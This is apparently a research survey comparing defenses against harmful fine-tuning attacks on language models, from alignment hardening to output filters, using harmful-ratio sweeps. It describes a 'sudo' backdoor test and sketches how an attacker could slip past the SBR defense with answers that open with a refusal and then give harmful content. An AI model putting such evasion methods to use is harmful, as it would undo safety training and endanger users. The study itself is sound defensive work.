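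| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |
| Lisa | 10.6 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 51.5 |

Booster with 2,000 examples had the same score as plain fine-tuning with 1,000. With 2,500, it matched plain fine-tuning with about 1,300, by interpolation. Booster therefore roughly doubled the amount of data that an attack needed, while Vaccine increased it by only about 13 to 26 percent by the same calculation. At N = 2,500, Vaccine's advantage was nearly gone, and Booster was level with Lisa, though it had been far ahead at N = 1,000.

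*Lisa* contains a similar experiment, also with p fixed at 0.1. Compared with plain fine-tuning, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 10.1 points with 1,000 examples, 3.9 with 2,000, 2.9 with 3,000 and 0.7 with 4,000, but raised it by 1.1 points with 5,000. Whether Vaccine fails at p = 0.1 therefore depends on the number of examples uploaded.

Longer training has a similar effect. *Safety Anchor* extended fine-tuning to 50 epochs, and the existing defenses it tested had harmful scores above 30 within the first ten.

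A high learning rate can remove almost all of the delay. At the rate used in *Antidote*, with 100 training examples, 20 of them harmful, Vaccine scored 66.4 and RepNoise 66.5, compared with 65.5 for plain fine-tuning.

Another experiment in *Safety Anchor* suggests why it is hard to block every route to harmful behavior. *Safety Anchor* confined each weight matrix's update to a random subspace that stayed fixed during training. Fine-tuning on harmful data raised the harmful score above 65 in all eight subspaces tested, and the eight updates were almost perpendicular to one another. A defense that blocks one harmful direction would therefore leave many others open. This bears on Booster only indirectly, because the experiment did not test whether those directions remain equally easy to use after Booster's alignment stage.

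Lisa restrains the model throughout training, so a longer attack is also restrained for longer. The model can still gradually become less safe, because in each phase Lisa measures distance from where the previous phase ended, not from the original aligned model, so small changes can add up. In *Lisa*, the defended model's harmful score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 examples to 40.2 with 5,000, and the undefended model's rose from 44.7 to 51.6.

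Lisa can also keep the harmful score low by preventing the model from learning the task. In *Antidote*'s set-size experiment, Lisa's harmful score was 52.8 with 100 examples and 52.4 with 1,000, far below the undefended scores, but accuracy on SST-2 was only 26.7 and 33.7 percent. With 3,000 examples, accuracy reached 91.2 percent and the harmful score rose to 64.3.

Hardening and regularization act at different stages, so a provider can use both. Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with Booster and then fine-tuned it with Lisa on GSM8K. The harmful score stayed flat as the harmful ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.2, with values of 1.6, 2.0, 2.1 and 1.8. Neither method achieved this alone. Average accuracy was 13.8 percent, between Lisa's and Booster's. The result is promising, but the sweep stops at a ratio of 0.2 and uses the low learning rate.

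Combining Vaccine with Lisa lowered the harmful score, but it still rose with the harmful ratio p. Between p = 0 and p = 0.2, the score increased from 27.9 to 36.2 with the combination and from 34.9 to 42.6 with Lisa alone.

### The original results and later tests

The disagreement is clearest at p = 0.1, which most of the papers tested. All these harmful scores come from SST-2 mixtures. Parentheses mark two doubtful numbers.

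| Paper | Model | No defense | Vaccine | Booster | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | Llama-2-7B | 55.2 | 48.2 | – | – |
| *Lisa* | Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 52.7 | – | 40.2 |
| *Antidote* | Llama-2-7B | 79.0 | 80.0 | – | 64.8 |
| *Booster* | Llama-2-7B | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 23.7 |
| *Booster* | Qwen2-7B | 25.5 | 16.8 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| *Booster* | Gemma-2-9B | 64.3 | 45.0 | 11.2 | 30.8 |
| *Safety Anchor* | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 52.5 |
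| *Safety Anchor* | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | (61.4) | (59.8) | 28.6 |
| *Safety Anchor* | Gemma-1.1-7B | 71.2 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 | 42.1 |

The most striking contrast is between Booster's harmful scores of 1.6 on Qwen2-7B and 59.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. The 59.8 may be a copying error, because *Safety Anchor* gives the same harmful score and task accuracy (92.89 percent) for Booster on Llama-3.1-8B. But Booster's scores on Qwen2.5-7B at the neighboring ratios were 51.4 and 67.7, so the results conflict even without that number. The Vaccine row for Qwen2.5-7B is less usable, because all four of its scores also appear in the Vaccine rows for the other two models and its printed average is the one for Llama.

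In *Antidote*, Vaccine scored 80.2, 80.0, 81.5 and 81.9 at the four harmful ratios from 0.05 to 0.5, each time slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. RepNoise did no better. Lisa still helped, although its score rose from 60.9 to 72.1. The researchers who ran these tests had developed Vaccine and Lisa themselves, so they probably knew how to tune them, although they now had a newer defense to promote. A provider using Vaccine could keep the learning rate low, but *Antidote* argues that some tasks need a high rate or many epochs to reach good accuracy.

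#### Different attacks under the same name

The original and later tests differ in training strength as well as in the models used. LoRA multiplies its added weights by alpha divided by rank, which is 4/32 (0.125) in *Booster* and 16/16 (1) in *Safety Anchor*. The same change in the LoRA weights therefore alters the model eight times as much in *Safety Anchor*, at the same nominal learning rate of 1e-5. *Safety Anchor* also uses batches of 32 examples instead of 10, which weakens the training by cutting the number of steps to about a third. Its attack is probably still stronger overall, which would fit the high scores of the undefended models.

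Booster can work even when the undefended score is high. On Gemma-2-9B, plain fine-tuning scored 64.3 and Booster only 11.2. But undefended scores level off as attacks get stronger, so two attacks of very different strength can both produce a score near 70, and a defense may withstand only the weaker one. Running Booster on Qwen2.5-7B with both LoRA factors would show how much of the conflict comes from a difference in attack strength.

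#### Different safety training

Entesari and Fazlyab kept Booster's main fine-tuning settings, including the LoRA factor, so a stronger attack cannot explain their result. On Qwen-3.5-4B, these are the harmful scores:

| | p = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.5 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| Vaccine | 57.5 | 60.4 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Booster | 46.4 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 66.5 |
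| Lisa | 39.5 | 42.1 | 44.7 | 48.9 |

Entesari and Fazlyab report that Vaccine and Booster are worse than no defense at every ratio. Given the variation between their three seeds, the result is clear for Vaccine at every ratio, but for Booster only at p = 0.25 and p = 0.5.

One weakness of their comparison is that they aligned the Vaccine and Booster models for 20 epochs but the plain model for only three. On two of their three models, three epochs of plain alignment had already raised the harmful score, so 20 epochs on the same safe answers might have raised it further, with or without a defense. A plain model aligned for 20 epochs would have been a fairer baseline. But a worse starting point cannot fully explain the result for Booster, because Booster's disadvantage grew from 3.9 points at p = 0.05 to 11.9 at p = 0.5.

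The finding that Vaccine and Booster are worse than no defense also comes from one small model and does not extend to the other models tested. On Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B at p = 0.5, the two defenses scored lower on harmfulness than plain fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons over three tasks, usually by a few points.

The safe answers used for alignment may matter more than the number of epochs. *Vaccine* and *Lisa*, like Entesari and Fazlyab, used answers labeled "safe" in BeaverTails. A model can learn from these to give harmless answers without refusing. In one *Vaccine* example, the model was asked for the scariest way to discipline a dog and recommended praise and treats. For Booster, Huang and colleagues took their data from a version of BeaverTails that Rosati and others had enriched, and the resulting model gave a long, explicit refusal when asked how deep to bury a body. After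 clean fine-tuning, the plainly aligned model in the Booster experiments had a harmful score of 1.3, compared with 48.6 in *Vaccine* and 34.6 in *Lisa*.

Booster may therefore work best on a model that has already learned to refuse firmly. The amount of safe data also matters. When Huang and colleagues reduced it from 5,000 examples to 500, Booster's harmful score at the default settings rose from 8.3 to 26.6, and Vaccine's rose from 28.3 to 60.2. No experiment has varied only the type of safe answers, so the effect of that type remains a conjecture.

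#### Settings chosen by rivals

Researchers who propose a new defense have little incentive to spend weeks tuning the old ones. *Safety Anchor* generally took the settings for Booster and Vaccine from the original papers, as did Entesari and Fazlyab. But Booster is sensitive to its settings. On Llama-2-7B, its harmful score rose from 5.2 to 77.2 when λ was raised from 20 to 100, and from 8.3 to 72.4 when the simulated step was raised from 0.1 to 0.5. Settings that work on Llama-2-7B could easily fail on a newer model.

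Booster also needs enough harmful examples in its alignment stage. It scored 5.1 with 50 examples but 54.0 with 20, which is much worse than plain fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Booster's best settings differ between tasks and that a provider cannot choose them separately for each user. This is a fair criticism of Booster. A provider aligns each model only once, so it can reasonably be expected to tune the defense for that model first. But it cannot tune for the user's data or training length, which it learns about only after alignment.

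The comparisons that favor Booster, including its sweep, could also understate how well Lisa works. Booster's developers chose a proximal strength of 0.01 for Lisa after searching over four values. In the original *Lisa* experiments, that strength gave a harmful score of 50.0, about the same as with no proximal term, while a strength of 1 gave 40.9. Booster's developers may have rejected the stronger setting because it reduced accuracy too much.

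The scores of Vaccine and Booster depend so much on tuning and training details that their rankings change from one paper to the next. Lisa's ranking is more stable. It beat plain fine-tuning in every row of the table above that includes it, although the 1.6-point gap on Qwen-3.5-4B is within the noise. In SafeTuneBed, Hossain and colleagues also found that Lisa had the gentlest slope as the harmful ratio rose.

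A backdoor test in *Safety Anchor* shows the same split between the two families. In a training set with p = 0.1, half of the harmful questions ended in the trigger word "sudo" and had harmful answers, while the other half had refusals. On test questions with the trigger, Vaccine scored 67.2 and Booster 63.2, close to the 65.7 of plain fine-tuning. Lisa scored 31.4 and DeepAlign 16.9. Without the trigger, every model scored below 4, so a provider who tested only ordinary harmful questions could not have told the defenses that failed from those that partly worked.

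## Do defenses that protect safety-related parameters hold at high ratios?

Some of these defenses hold very well if judged only by harmful score. In Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison, SafeLoRA and AsFT left a model about as harmful at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.05. But when the task was grade-school math, both also kept the model from learning it. SaLoRA, a related method, gave no protection at any ratio.

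All these methods assume that safety depends on particular weights, directions or internal states. If so, a defense can protect those and leave the rest of the model free to learn.

### What each method restricts

EWC (elastic weight consolidation) adds this penalty on moving important weights:

(λ/2) × Σ F_i × (w_i − w_i*)²,

where w_i* is the value of weight i in the aligned model. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's output depends on that weight.

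SafeLoRA and AsFT both use the alignment direction, the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned base version. SafeLoRA acts only after training. In selected layers, it keeps the part of the LoRA update that lies in a subspace built from the alignment direction and discards the rest.

AsFT applies a similar restriction during training. It splits each weight update into a part along the alignment direction and a remainder, ΔW⊥, and minimizes

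task loss + λ × ‖ΔW⊥‖².

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, justify penalizing weight changes outside the alignment direction by measuring how far they could push a model's weights before it became unsafe. Llama-2 tolerated a push about 13 times as long along the alignment direction as along a harmful one, and for Gemma-2 the ratio was about 67. The paper calls this safe region a "narrow safety basin." However, the user's task may also need weight changes outside the alignment direction, and the penalty would restrict those too.

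Before training, SaLoRA computes a safety direction from examples of safe answers. At every training step, it removes the part of the gradient that points along this direction, so that training does not disturb it.

SafeGrad, which Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *SafeGrad*, intervenes only when the user's data and the safety data pull in opposite directions. Each step computes one gradient on the user's data, g_user, and one on safety data, g_align. If their dot product is negative, SafeGrad replaces the user's gradient with

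g_user′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) × g_align.

The new gradient is perpendicular to g_align, so a small step along it leaves the alignment loss unchanged to a first approximation. SafeGrad then adds g_align, which moves the model back toward safety. SafeGrad computes the alignment loss by comparing the model's full output probabilities with those of the original aligned model.

Yi and colleagues found that the conflict between the two gradients grows with the harmful ratio. The cosine between them was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 at p = 0.25, −0.09 at p = 0.5 and −0.16 at p = 1. Even at p = 1, the gradients are nearly perpendicular, so each correction removes only a small part of the user's gradient.

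The chance-constrained method of Entesari and Fazlyab also corrects gradients. Its stated goal is that at most 5 percent of the safe answers have r_i above 0.1, where r_i is the rise since alignment in the loss on answer i. Counting answers gives no usable gradient, so the method replaces the count with a ramp:

average of max(1 + 10 × (r_i − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05.

With these settings the ramp simplifies to max(10 × r_i, 0), and the constraint becomes

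average of max(r_i, 0) ≤ 0.005.

This guarantees the stated goal, by Markov's inequality, but it is much stricter than that goal. If the loss on every safe answer rose by 0.01, the model would break the constraint even though no answer came near the threshold of 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab argue against controlling average safety, but their main setting caps an average, though improvements on some answers cannot offset declines on others. The strictness may explain some of the method's loss of accuracy.

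Antidote and Panacea edit the weights after fine-tuning. Antidote scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input on harmful examples, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. (*Antidote* gives 20 percent as the default share, but its main result at p = 0.2 is identical to the one it lists for 10 percent.)

Panacea adds a small change ε to the finished weights, in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest:

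ε = ρ × ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖.

Here h is the loss on a set of harmful examples that the provider holds, and ρ is the size of the change. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tried random noise, which also lowered the harmful score but hurt performance on the user's task. Panacea therefore trains the weights during fine-tuning so that later adding ε will raise the harmful loss as much as possible.

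*Safety Anchor* proposes Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), which constrains the output of the model's last layer rather than its weights. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state and a fixed vector for that token. To give a harmful answer, the model must therefore produce a final hidden state that favors harmful tokens, however its weights change. SBR stores the aligned model's final hidden states for a few harmful questions, called anchors (eight by default), and penalizes squared distance from those states during fine-tuning.

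### The sweep on Qwen-3.5-4B

Entesari and Fazlyab tested five of these methods on SST-2. The first four columns give harmful scores.

| | p = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Accuracy at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.5 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 97.3 |
| SaLoRA | 43.0 | 46.7 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 97.5 |
| SafeGrad | 37.7 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 96.7 |
| AsFT | 37.8 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 95.2 |
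| SafeLoRA | 35.1 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 95.2 |
| Chance-constrained | 31.1 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 95.7 |

The aligned model scored 35.0 before fine-tuning. SafeLoRA and AsFT stay within three points of that score at every ratio. The chance-constrained method stays at or slightly below 35.0, and its rise of 2.9 points is within the variation between seeds. SafeGrad's rise of 6.8 points exceeds that variation, since the 95 percent interval for that gap is about ±3 points, but SafeGrad still blocks about half of the harm that plain fine-tuning adds at p = 0.5. SaLoRA is indistinguishable from plain fine-tuning.

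A flat curve is informative only if the undefended model's curve rises over the same range. Between p = 0.05 and p = 0.5, Antidote's harmful score rose from 61.2 to 64.5. Plain fine-tuning rose by almost the same amount, from 76.7 to 80.2, because it had already reached its plateau. *Antidote* presents its small increase as a sign that the defense is insensitive to the ratio, but the curve was flat because of the experimental setup. The defense did lower the plateau by about 15 points, which is useful.

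Another experiment in *Antidote* raises doubts about whether the method finds harmful weights in particular. Choosing which weights to remove with harmful examples gave an average harmful score of 67.4 over the four ratios, compared with 68.5 with purely benign examples. Plain fine-tuning averaged 78.8 in the main sweep, so if that baseline applies here too, about nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on harmful examples. Removing many influential weights may simply disrupt whatever the model learned most recently.

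### What a flat curve can hide

A provider could keep the harmful score constant across ratios by discarding the user's data and returning the aligned model. For Qwen-3.5-4B, this would give a harmful score of 35.0 and an SST-2 accuracy of 94.0 percent. SafeLoRA's results at p = 0.5 are close to this, with a harmful score of 36.3 and an accuracy of 95.2 percent. The SST-2 sweep therefore cannot distinguish a defense that blocks only harmful learning from one that blocks nearly all learning.

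Easy classification tasks have this weakness because the model can already do them. It could recognize a positive movie review before fine-tuning, and at most it has to learn to answer with a label. The scoring makes this worse by counting an answer as correct if the right label appears anywhere in it, so an answer that lists several topics could pass. That may be why the developer's Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100 percent on 200 AG News items before any fine-tuning, which is implausible for a task with many borderline cases.

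On GSM8K, there is more to learn. The aligned model solved 17.0 percent of the problems, and plain fine-tuning raised this to 63.3 percent at p = 0.5. The same fine-tuning raised the harmful score from 35.0 to 63.7. For each defense, one can ask what share of each rise remained:

harm absorbed = (HS − 35.0) / (63.7 − 35.0)

task learned = (FA − 17.0) / (63.3 − 17.0)

| GSM8K, p = 0.5 | HS | Harm absorbed | Accuracy | Task learned |
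|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLoRA | 35.8 | 3% | 13.5 | −8% |
| AsFT | 34.8 | −1% | 13.8 | −7% |
| Chance-constrained | 36.0 | 3% | 26.7 | 21% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 51% | 54.2 | 80% |
| SaLoRA | 65.6 | 107% | 65.5 | 105% |

With SafeLoRA and AsFT, the model finished slightly worse at math than it started. Harmful data did not cause this, because accuracy was just as low at p = 0.05, at about 15 percent for both methods. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the apparent safety advantage of these methods is really model degradation, and the results support this conclusion.

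A defense that slowed all learning equally would have similar shares in the two columns. SafeGrad and the chance-constrained method both do better than that, so they are at least partly selective. SafeGrad lets the model learn most of the task but also half of the harmful behavior, while the chance-constrained method blocks nearly all of the harmful behavior but also about four fifths of the task learning. The chance-constrained method reaches higher accuracy at lower ratios (38 to 40 percent), and its result at p = 0.5 varies a lot between seeds (a standard deviation of 11 points).

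An accuracy of 17 percent is low for a model of this generation, likely in part because Entesari and Fazlyab cut off each answer at 256 tokens. A model that reasons at length may never reach its final number. If so, fine-tuning may have taught the model brevity more than arithmetic. A user would still notice that SafeLoRA and AsFT had removed the improvement.

EWC, an older method, also reduces task accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' *Lisa* experiments, its harmful score rose from 38.3 at p = 0 to 46.5 at p = 0.3, compared with 34.6 to 53.6 for plain fine-tuning. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 45.2 percent with no harmful data and between 8.7 and 13.9 percent at the other ratios. EWC restricted parameter changes so tightly that the model performed poorly even on this easy task.

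LDIFS keeps a model's internal features close to those of the aligned model. In *Antidote*, at p = 0.2, it reached 93.2 percent on SST-2, only two points below plain fine-tuning, but on GSM8K it reached 6.1 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning at a learning rate a thousand times lower, which barely changes the model, reached 4.3 percent on GSM8K. The SST-2 result alone would therefore suggest, wrongly, that LDIFS has little effect on task accuracy.

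### Methods that report keeping both

In their developers' tests, several defenses kept harmful scores low without reducing accuracy on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat at p = 0.1 and found that AsFT lowered the harmful score from 56.0 to 14.4 while accuracy rose from 23.8 to 26.0 percent. In the same test, SafeLoRA also preserved accuracy, at 23.6 percent, but left the harmful score at 36.0.

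The strength of the restriction could plausibly explain why these results conflict with the later ones. Entesari and Fazlyab used the same λ for AsFT as Yang and colleagues, but with a different model, a fifth of the learning rate and other LoRA settings. A λ that allows learning in one setup can prevent it in another. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy drop once λ exceeded 10.

AsFT also looks good in its original sweep, on AG News. From p = 0.05 to p = 0.2, its harmful score rose from 2.0 to 6.0, while the score for plain fine-tuning rose from 16.4 to 46.8. SafeLoRA stayed below 6 up to p = 0.15, then jumped to 20.0 at p = 0.2. That jump could reflect one unusually harmful training run rather than a breaking point in SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA edits a model after plain fine-tuning, and the score for plain fine-tuning nearly doubled at the same step, from 24.4 to 46.8.

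In its developers' tests, SafeGrad's harmful score changed the least as the proportion of harmful data (p) increased. On Gemma-3-4B with SST-2, the score stayed between 3.3 and 4.4 from p = 0.05 to p = 0.25, while plain fine-tuning rose from 34.9 to 53.8. On GSM8K, SafeGrad's accuracy averaged 66.2 percent over the five ratios, compared with 60.0 percent for plain fine-tuning. SafeGrad used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, mainly because it has to run a second copy of the model for reference.

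In the rerun on Qwen-3.5-4B, SafeGrad's scores were roughly ten times as high. Much of that difference comes from the starting point, because SafeGrad teaches the model to imitate the aligned model, which in the rerun already gave harmful answers to 35 percent of the prompts. The two groups also used different classifiers. Neither difference explains why the score rose with the ratio in the rerun. That may be partly because the correction is only approximate. SafeGrad estimates the alignment gradient from a small batch at each step, and the optimizer then rescales each weight's update separately, so the final step is no longer exactly perpendicular to that gradient.

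SBR has the strongest published combination of safety and accuracy. These are its harmful scores on SST-2:

| | p = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 4.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 |

The undefended models scored between 58 and 74. Qwen's curve is flat, while Gemma's more than doubles, though from a very low level. On GSM8K with Llama at p = 0.1, SBR had a harmful score of 5.6 and an accuracy of 82.6 percent, compared with 71.1 and 82.8 percent for plain fine-tuning. SBR adds only about 7 percent to the computation. These results come from SBR's developers, and SafeGrad's original curve was just as low before another group tested it.

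High GSM8K accuracy is also weaker evidence of learning when the model was already good at math. Modern instruction-tuned models can solve many of these problems without fine-tuning, and training on short textbook solutions can make them worse. A defense that holds the model near its original state would then raise accuracy without helping it learn anything. This could explain why SafeGrad beat plain fine-tuning on Gemma-3-4B. It could also explain why DeepAlign, which keeps the opening of each answer close to the original model's, did better on GSM8K than both SBR and plain fine-tuning in *Safety Anchor*. Reporting accuracy before fine-tuning would show whether the model had improved.

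Panacea's test avoids this problem, because it uses the plain version of Llama-2-7B, which starts out very weak at math. These are the results on GSM8K with N = 1,000:

| | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, HS | 5.2 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| Panacea, HS | 1.8 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 46.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning, accuracy | 16.4 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
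| Panacea, accuracy | 15.0 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 17.4 |

Panacea keeps the full benefit of fine-tuning, but its harmful score climbs steadily as the harmful ratio p rises. It removes 64 percent of the harmful answers at p = 0.05 and 33 percent at p = 0.25. Antidote, tested on the same model at p = 0.2 and a higher learning rate, lowered the harmful score on GSM8K from 77.8 to 65.3 and accuracy from 21.9 to 16.1 percent.

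SafeGrad on Llama-3.1-8B, as tested by Entesari and Fazlyab, is the best example of keeping both safety and task accuracy when the model still has to learn the task. At p = 0.5, plain fine-tuning raised GSM8K accuracy from 17.5 to 35.5 percent, and SafeGrad reached 35.8. The harmful score rose from 78.6 to 82.4 with SafeGrad and to 89.4 without it. SafeGrad therefore kept the full accuracy gain with about a third of the increase in harmful score, although the aligned model was already very unsafe before fine-tuning.

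### Can training go around the restriction?

*Safety Anchor* argues that most of these restrictions eventually fail because a large model has far more weights than it needs. If a defense blocks one way of making the model harmful, training will reach the same result in another way that satisfies the restriction. The test with a penalty on weight distance supports this, since the model became harmful without moving any farther from its safe starting point. Harmless training on SST-2 moved the weights more than twice as far, so a distance limit loose enough for the user's task would also let the model become harmful.

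The experiment with random subspaces tests the same idea for directions. It restricts the change in each weight matrix to

ΔW = B × Aᵀ,

where A is a random list of numbers that stays fixed and B is a list that training can adjust. If G is the gradient of the harmful loss for the full matrix, the gradient for B is G × A. For a random A, this is zero with probability zero unless G itself is zero. Almost any random subspace therefore contains some small step that makes harmful answers more likely. The overlap between two such changes is

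(B₁ᵀB₂) × (A₁ᵀA₂),

and because two random lists with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular, the changes are too.

The mathematics guarantees only that a first small step exists. The evidence that training can continue in the same subspace until the model is thoroughly harmful comes from the experiment, in which training succeeded in every subspace.

This argument predicts SaLoRA's failure. Removing one safety direction from the gradient leaves every perpendicular direction open, and training needs only one that works. Freezing weights should have the same problem. In *Lisa*, Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wei and others that freezing the weights most critical for safety does not effectively stop harmful fine-tuning.

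The argument applies less directly to SafeLoRA and Antidote. Harmful learning and learning of the user's task can both adapt to a restriction, but only if it is present during training. SafeLoRA cuts down the update after training, and an attacker who controls only the data cannot correct for that. Learning of the user's task cannot adapt either, which may be why SafeLoRA lost all the improvement in math.

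Redundancy also affects how to interpret a flat curve, because fine-tuning takes time to get around a restriction. In the distance test, all the training data was harmful, but the harmful score was only 8 after 60 steps. Since even p = 1 did little damage by then, a ratio sweep stopped at that point would probably have produced a low, nearly flat curve. The same defense had failed by step 600, so a sweep at a single training length cannot rule out that a defense only delays the damage.

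The curves on Qwen-3.5-4B stayed flat under a fairly demanding test. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and raising p from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the number of exposures to harmful examples from 1,000 to 10,000. But adding exposures within a fixed number of steps does not test the effect of longer training, and a provider cannot know in advance how long a user's task will need. Repeating the lowest and highest ratios at several training lengths would check this with little compute.

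*Antidote* varied the training length on GSM8K at a harmful ratio of p = 0.2. From 1 to 40 epochs, Antidote's harmful score ranged from 61.5 to 66.8 with no clear trend, while the score for LDIFS, which acts during training, rose from 56.7 to 72.4. In *Safety Anchor*, SBR remained effective after 50 epochs.

SBR's developers attribute its durability to the penalty acting on the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30, and 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer. When the penalty is applied earlier, the remaining layers can rebuild the harmful answer. A single anchor lowered the score from 67.8 to about 6, apparently because harmful questions have similar final hidden states. Their average squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for movie reviews.

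Anchoring the last layer may still leave SBR open to attack. SBR anchors the hidden state at the end of the question, which determines the first token of the answer, but it does not directly constrain later tokens. An attacker could write training examples in which each answer opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful instructions. These examples would agree with the anchor on the first token, so the penalty would do little to keep the model from learning them. The harmful pairs in the SBR sweeps come from BeaverTails and were not written to exploit this gap, so the low scores at p = 0.3 are little evidence that SBR would withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

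## How do defenses that detect harmful content fare as the ratio changes?

Some defenses that detect harmful examples keep the harmful score near 1 even at p = 0.9. Most such results come from mixtures in which the harmful and benign examples have little in common, such as questions about crime mixed with movie reviews. When one group drew both kinds from the same data set, its filter missed 41 percent of the harmful examples at p = 0.3.

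Unlike the other defenses, these have to tell harmful examples from benign ones. The harmful ratio determines how many of each there are to sort and, for some methods, also changes how well the detection score separates them.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of harmful examples and wrongly drops 5 percent of benign ones. With N = 1,000, it gives these average results:

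| p | Harmful removed | Benign removed | Harmful share of what it removes | Harmful left | Total left | Ratio left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 0.5 | 941 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 45 | 68% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 855 | 5 | 99% | 45 | 140 | 32% |

At a low ratio, most of what the filter removes is harmless, so an honest customer pays for the protection in lost data. At a high ratio, nearly everything it removes is harmful, but what remains can still be a dangerous training set. If c is the share of harmful examples caught and d the share of benign ones dropped, then

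p′ / (1 − p′) = (1 − c) / (1 − d) × p / (1 − p),

where p′ is the ratio after filtering. This filter divides the odds of drawing a harmful example by 19, whatever the ratio was at the start.

The number of harmful examples left after filtering matters more than their ratio, because the count is usually a better measure of how much harmful training the model receives. Ten harmful examples were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 25 or 45 that this filter misses could do serious damage. They would probably do much less under *Booster*'s gentle settings, especially since a filtered set of 140 examples takes only 280 steps over 20 epochs.

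The number of harmful examples left also grows with the size of the upload. With N = 100,000 and p = 0.01, the same filter leaves 50, more than it leaves at p = 0.9 in the table.

### Filters that score each example

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, propose a filter called SAFT. It takes the model's hidden embedding of each example, subtracts the average over the whole upload, and finds the direction v along which the embeddings vary most. The score of example i is

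s_i = (z_i · v)²,

where z_i is the centered embedding. SAFT removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose with the help of 100 labeled examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on what was left of 3,000 BeaverTails examples, harmful and benign. These are the harmful scores, averaged over three runs:

| | p = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
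| No filter | 35.2 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Random removal | 32.8 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| SAFT | 27.6 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 28.8 | 29.6 |

Random removal drops as many examples as SAFT does, so it shows how much of SAFT's benefit comes from training on less data. At p = 0.3, the smaller dataset accounts for 3.4 of the 11.3 points.

SAFT's curve is nearly flat, but its detection is poor. Choi and colleagues report that at p = 0.3 it caught 59 percent of the harmful examples, and that 54 percent of the examples it flagged were harmful. By these figures, it removed about 530 of the 900 harmful examples along with 452 benign ones, so 370 of the 2,018 examples that remained, or 18 percent, were harmful.

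A perfect filter, which removed exactly the examples labeled harmful, did no better than SAFT, scoring 32.0 against SAFT's 29.6. Choi and colleagues suggest that some examples labeled benign also weaken safety, and that SAFT removes some of those too. This is plausible given how noisy the BeaverTails labels are, although part of the gap could be chance. The harmful examples raised the score only about nine points above the 32 reached without them, so the sweep could show little of what a better filter might achieve.

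SAFT's scoring formula implies that detection should break down when half the data is harmful, a ratio the sweep does not reach. If the harmful and benign embeddings form two tight clusters a distance D apart, and p is the harmful fraction, the overall average lies (1 − p)D from the harmful cluster and pD from the benign one, so the scores are (1 − p)²D² and p²D². At p = 0.3, harmful examples score about five times as high as benign ones. At p = 0.5 the scores are equal, and beyond that SAFT would remove the benign examples first. Real embeddings are messier, but any method that treats harmful examples as outliers needs them to be a minority.

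GradShield scores an example by its expected effect on safety. It takes one harmful question and defines S as the model's preference for starting the answer with "I" (as in "I cannot") rather than "Sure". The score is essentially

∇L · ∇S,

where L is the loss on the training example. A training step moves the weights against ∇L, so a high score means that learning this example would lower S.

With GradShield, the provider first fine-tunes on the whole upload and tests the result. If the model passes the safety test, the provider releases it without filtering, which avoids discarding good data from honest customers. Otherwise, GradShield scores the examples, tries a threshold, removes the examples that score above it, and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest. If the new model fails the test, the search continues. If no threshold gives acceptable safety and task performance, the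 provider rejects the job.

The sweep in *GradShield* uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its attack success rate is the percentage of answers to 100 harmful questions that contain no refusal keyword.

| p | No defense | After one search | After two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 | – |
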